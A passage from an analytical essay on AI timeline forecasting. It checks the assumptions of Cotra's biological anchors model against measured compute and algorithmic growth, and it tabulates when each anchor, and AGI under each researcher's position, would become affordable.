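On these assumptions, the largest training run reaches the lifetime anchor in about 2028. Five years of algorithmic progress reduce the requirement from 1e28 to 3.7e27 FLOP by 2025, when $1 billion buys 4e26 FLOP, about a ninth of what is needed. Rising spending, falling compute prices and better algorithms together shrink that gap by a factor of 2.3 each year, so it closes in a little under three years.

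With all six anchors, the model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She told Filan that giving the anchors equal weights, or using only the three neural network anchors, barely changed the median. Equal weights did change the probabilities for the next five or ten years, because they put more weight on the lifetime anchor.

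Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, whereas she had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. If AI made research ten times faster, a problem that would have taken people ten years would take one. She also found that she had underestimated FLOP per dollar in 2020 by almost a factor of ten, but at her growth rates, correcting this brings the date forward by only two or three years.

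In those two years, she hadn't seen a model that could learn from about as little data as people need. She had come to think that the first transformative models could lack this ability, and that models with it would probably come after AI had sped up research. Her 2040 median therefore isn't a forecast of when machines will learn from experience as well as people do.

### How the assumptions turned out

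Cotra's forecast of physical compute was close. She expected the largest training run of 2025 to use about 4e26 FLOP, and outsiders estimate that Grok 4 used about 5e26. At $3 per chip-hour, that much compute costs about $1 billion, as she predicted, though a company that owns its chips pays less.

Algorithms improved much faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Physical training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become 3 times more efficient each year, so effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year. The forecasts had assumed 3.6-fold for the total, including only about 1.3-fold for algorithms. Over ten years, algorithmic progress of 1.3-fold a year reduces the compute needed by a factor of 14, compared with 59,000 for threefold progress.

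Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months, or falling about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can do yet. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while harder tasks left more room for improvement.

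More recent measurements support the higher rate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Cotra said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also noted that she spent relatively little time on any of the three inputs that turn a compute requirement into a date.

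In 2023, her colleague Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research. Its median was 2043. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, its date moved to 2030.

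Faster growth explains only part of that shift. With the new growth rates alone, Davidson's model reaches full automation in about 2034. A date near 2030 also requires lowering the estimated compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to about 2e32 effective FLOP. The argument for lowering it is that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, so full automation couldn't be as far away as Davidson had assumed. That percentage is a guess, so it is a much weaker reason to change the date than the measured growth rates.

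Other forecasters made the opposite error. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, about several inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into the model and got a median date of about 2090. The superforecasters expected compute prices to halve every 4.1 years and spending on the largest run to double only every 8.4 years. The slow growth in spending made the most difference.

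The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Llama 3.1's final run alone used about $60 million of compute at $2 per chip-hour. They also didn't accept the model itself. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median forecast was under 4%.

### Dates from present trends

The table starts from Grok 4's training run of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since mid-2020, matching that run with mid-2020 algorithms would take 243 times as much compute, so it counts as 1.2e29 effective FLOP. In the third column, growth continues at 10.7-fold a year.

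The fourth column slows growth from mid-2029, when Redwood Research expects compute scaling to start slowing. It then uses the pace Cotra assumed for after 2025, with spending and algorithmic efficiency each doubling every two years and compute prices halving every 2.5 years, so effective compute grows 2.6-fold a year. The last column keeps this slowdown and adds Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress. The 1e35 row uses Kokotajlo's figure for a search much more efficient than natural selection, and takes its limit from the evolution anchor.

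| Anchor | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Trends continue | Growth slows in 2029 | Slowdown and Cotra's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 1e28 | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 2027 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2029 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 2030 | 2032 | 2038 |
| Efficient evolutionary search | 1e35 | 2031 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 2034 | 2040 | 2048 |
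| Evolution | 1e41 | 2037 | 2048 | 2055 |

Disagreements about the anchors change the dates less when growth is rapid. The 13 orders of magnitude between the adjusted lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor take less than 13 years at 10.7-fold growth a year, but 31 years at 2.6-fold. Marius Hobbhahn criticised Cotra's model for treating important growth rates as single fixed values. The table supports his criticism, because slower growth after 2029 delays the date for the evolution anchor by 11 years even when the anchor itself stays the same.

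### Whether the hardware could exist

Companies could plausibly build the hardware needed for the dates up to about 2030. Shah and colleagues discuss a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, who looked for obstacles to a training run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030. The run would need data centres drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts. They projected that computing power equal to 100 million H100s could be available for a single run, which would be enough. They thought that power, chips and data would probably all be available, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The 3.6-fold trend reaches 2e29 FLOP in early 2030, close to their estimate.

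The trend looks much less realistic after that. With chips as efficient as today's, the largest run would use 1% of a year's world electricity by about 2031. Even with steadily cheaper compute, it would also cost more than Cotra's spending limit of 1% of US GDP, roughly $300 billion today, from 2031 onwards.

If both trends continued to 2037, better algorithms would cut the evolution anchor by a factor of 80 million, leaving 1.4e33 FLOP for hardware to supply. A run that size on today's chips would use 14 years of the world's electricity. To fit it into 1% of one year's supply, chips would have to become 1,400 times more efficient, which would make them nearly 30 times more efficient than the human brain. At Cotra's rate of price decline, the run would cost about $120 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year.

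Slower growth doesn't solve this problem. In the fourth column, algorithms improve less, so hardware has to do more, and the run in 2048 needs 8.6e33 FLOP. In the last column, the run needs 1e36 FLOP, which would take 10,000 years of electricity on today's chips. These dates show only when the curves cross, and such a run is unlikely to happen.

A more realistic calculation caps physical compute at 1e31 FLOP, which is what chips ten times as efficient as today's could perform with 1% of the world's electricity for a year. Better algorithms would then have to supply a factor of ten billion to reach the evolution anchor. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year from 2020, it would reach that factor in 2041, but that is 100,000 times the improvement Cotra thought possible. A run at the 1e35 level would need about 1e30 physical FLOP in the early 2030s, which would be very expensive but close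 to what the power supply might allow.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress may be too low. At the measured rate, language-model algorithms had improved 243-fold by mid-2025, more than twice the limit she set for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Either she underestimated how far algorithms could improve, or some of the measured improvement doesn't help with the kind of model whose arrival she was forecasting.

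### Passing the lifetime anchor

By the same calculation, the largest training run reached 1e28 effective FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor, around mid-2024. If the trend has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use about 2.5e30 effective FLOP, or 250 times that median. No model yet does nearly all the cognitive work that people do.

This is evidence against the specific claim that a lifetime's compute, with a generous allowance for inefficiency, would produce AGI using today's algorithms. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because the anchor's distribution is centered on 1e28 with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. A run of 1.2e29 therefore rules out only about half of the anchor's probability, and a run of 2.5e30 not much more.

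It is almost no evidence against the possibility of a better learner that nobody has discovered, because language models did not test one. Cotra told Filan that she gave the lifetime anchor a low weight partly because such a learner would have to work quite differently from existing machine learning.

AlphaStar and the search behind DiscoRL, which are closer to what Sutton and Silver want, each used at most a tenth of the compute in a raw lifetime. Their failure to reach AGI is weak evidence of what such agents could do with 1e28 FLOP.

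### Whether progress on language models carries over

The algorithmic factor *A* comes almost entirely from language models and image classifiers. Using it to predict when an agent that learns from experience will arrive assumes that the same improvements would help that agent, and many might not. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes the threefold yearly fall in the cost of developing a model to new training techniques and better data, but cleaner text would not help an agent that learns without human data.

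Byrnes's nanochat breakdown gives a rough idea of how much would remain. The 12.5-fold saving from algorithms and engineering over seven years works out to 1.4-fold a year, or a doubling about every two years, the same rate Cotra assumed for her anchors that require more compute. The true rate could be higher, because nanochat is a small model and larger ones seem to benefit more from new algorithms.

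If only this 1.4-fold improvement carries over, and physical compute continues to grow 3.6-fold a year, the crossing dates move later:

| Anchor | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Algorithms improve 1.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, adjusted | 2024 | 2026 |
| Short horizon | 2027 | 2030 |
| Efficient evolutionary search | 2031 | 2036 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2044 |

Even these dates assume that developers would devote their largest runs to agents of this kind. Developers have increased the share of compute for reinforcement learning, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate. Once it takes up most of a training run, it can grow only as fast as the run does.

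Some progress on language models will probably also carry over to agents that learn from experience. Faster chips, better methods for training large networks and more efficient network designs help almost any neural network. Many of the techniques that reduce the compute needed to run language models would also reduce the compute needed to process an agent's experience. Whether sample efficiency will improve is uncertain, because an algorithm that halves the compute for each token can leave the number of tokens unchanged. An agent acting in real time gains little from using less compute if it still needs centuries of practice.

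### Dating a discovery

If someone discovers how to build a learner as efficient as a person, a lack of compute will hardly delay building it. On present trends, the largest training runs will reach 3e28 physical FLOP in 2028. That is the top of the range estimated for present methods, and a much better learner would need less. The date therefore depends on when someone makes the discovery and how long it takes to turn it into a working system.

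We have no trend for measuring progress towards an idea that nobody has had, but we can work out what different guesses imply if we assume that researchers have the same chance of finding the learner each year, starting in late 2026. We then add ten years for development, which is Byrnes's figure for the time from insight to wide industrial use and a generous allowance.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Median date of discovery | With ten years of development |
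|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2033 | 2043 |
| 5% | 2040 | 2050 |
| 2% | 2061 | 2071 |

All three rates are defensible. Researchers have looked for better learning algorithms for decades without finding one as good as the brain's, which favours a low rate. But experiments at the scale of a human lifetime became affordable only recently. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 1e26 FLOP, or 100 raw lifetimes. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If researchers mostly find new methods by running large experiments, the yearly chance should rise as more groups can afford them.

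Compute trends could also affect the date indirectly. If language models automate AI research, they might find the better learner themselves. If the chance of discovery is 5% a year until 2030, and AI then does ten years' worth of research every year, the median discovery date moves from 2040 to about 2031. Cotra described essentially this route in 2022, with inefficient models speeding up the research that later produces efficient ones.

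The tenfold speed-up is a strong assumption. Experiments on agents that act in the real world take time no matter how quickly AI can design them, and a model trained on existing research may be worse at finding a new method than at improving a familiar one. But even a threefold speed-up from 2030 would bring the median to about 2033. How soon language models can do research therefore matters for the forecast even if they never become AGI themselves.

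### Dates for each position

Each range below assumes that its position is right about how AGI will learn. For positions that need a discovery, the dates are medians from the guesses above, and the earliest date assumes almost no development time. The other dates show when the compute becomes affordable, not when AGI arrives, and they don't include the time the run itself would take.

| Position | Range | Input that moves it most |
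|---|---|---|
| Sutton, and Silver if people design the rule | 2033 to 2071 | The yearly chance of discovering the learner |
| Silver, if automated search finds the rule | 2026 to 2034 | How quickly discovered rules improve with more search |
| LeCun | By 2028 if present video methods are good enough, otherwise 2033 to 2071 | How efficiently models learn from video |
| Imitation is enough | 2027 to 2038 | Effective horizon length |
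| Developers must repeat evolution's search | 2031 to 2033 at 1e35 FLOP, with no feasible date at 1e41 | How much more efficiently than nature developers can search |
| Yudkowsky | No specific date, but before the 2050s | How often new methods arrive |

Estimates for automated search range from 1e27 FLOP, which the largest runs should have reached in early 2026, to 1e33 FLOP for a search a million times longer. Assuming algorithms improve from their 2025 level, 1e33 FLOP becomes affordable in 2031 on present trends, or in 2034 if growth slows. Both dates assume that the search eventually finds a good rule.

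For imitation, the early date comes from the short-horizon anchor, and the late date comes from the medium-horizon anchor with slower growth and Cotra's limits. A forecaster who expected a smaller model trained with about 1.4e28 FLOP to be enough would have predicted 2024. If training also needs feedback over months or years, the long-horizon anchor applies and gives a date between 2034 and 2048.

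Yudkowsky gives no range because he rejects using biological compute to predict dates. He did expect AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up well so far, although the faster progress has come from existing methods rather than new ones.
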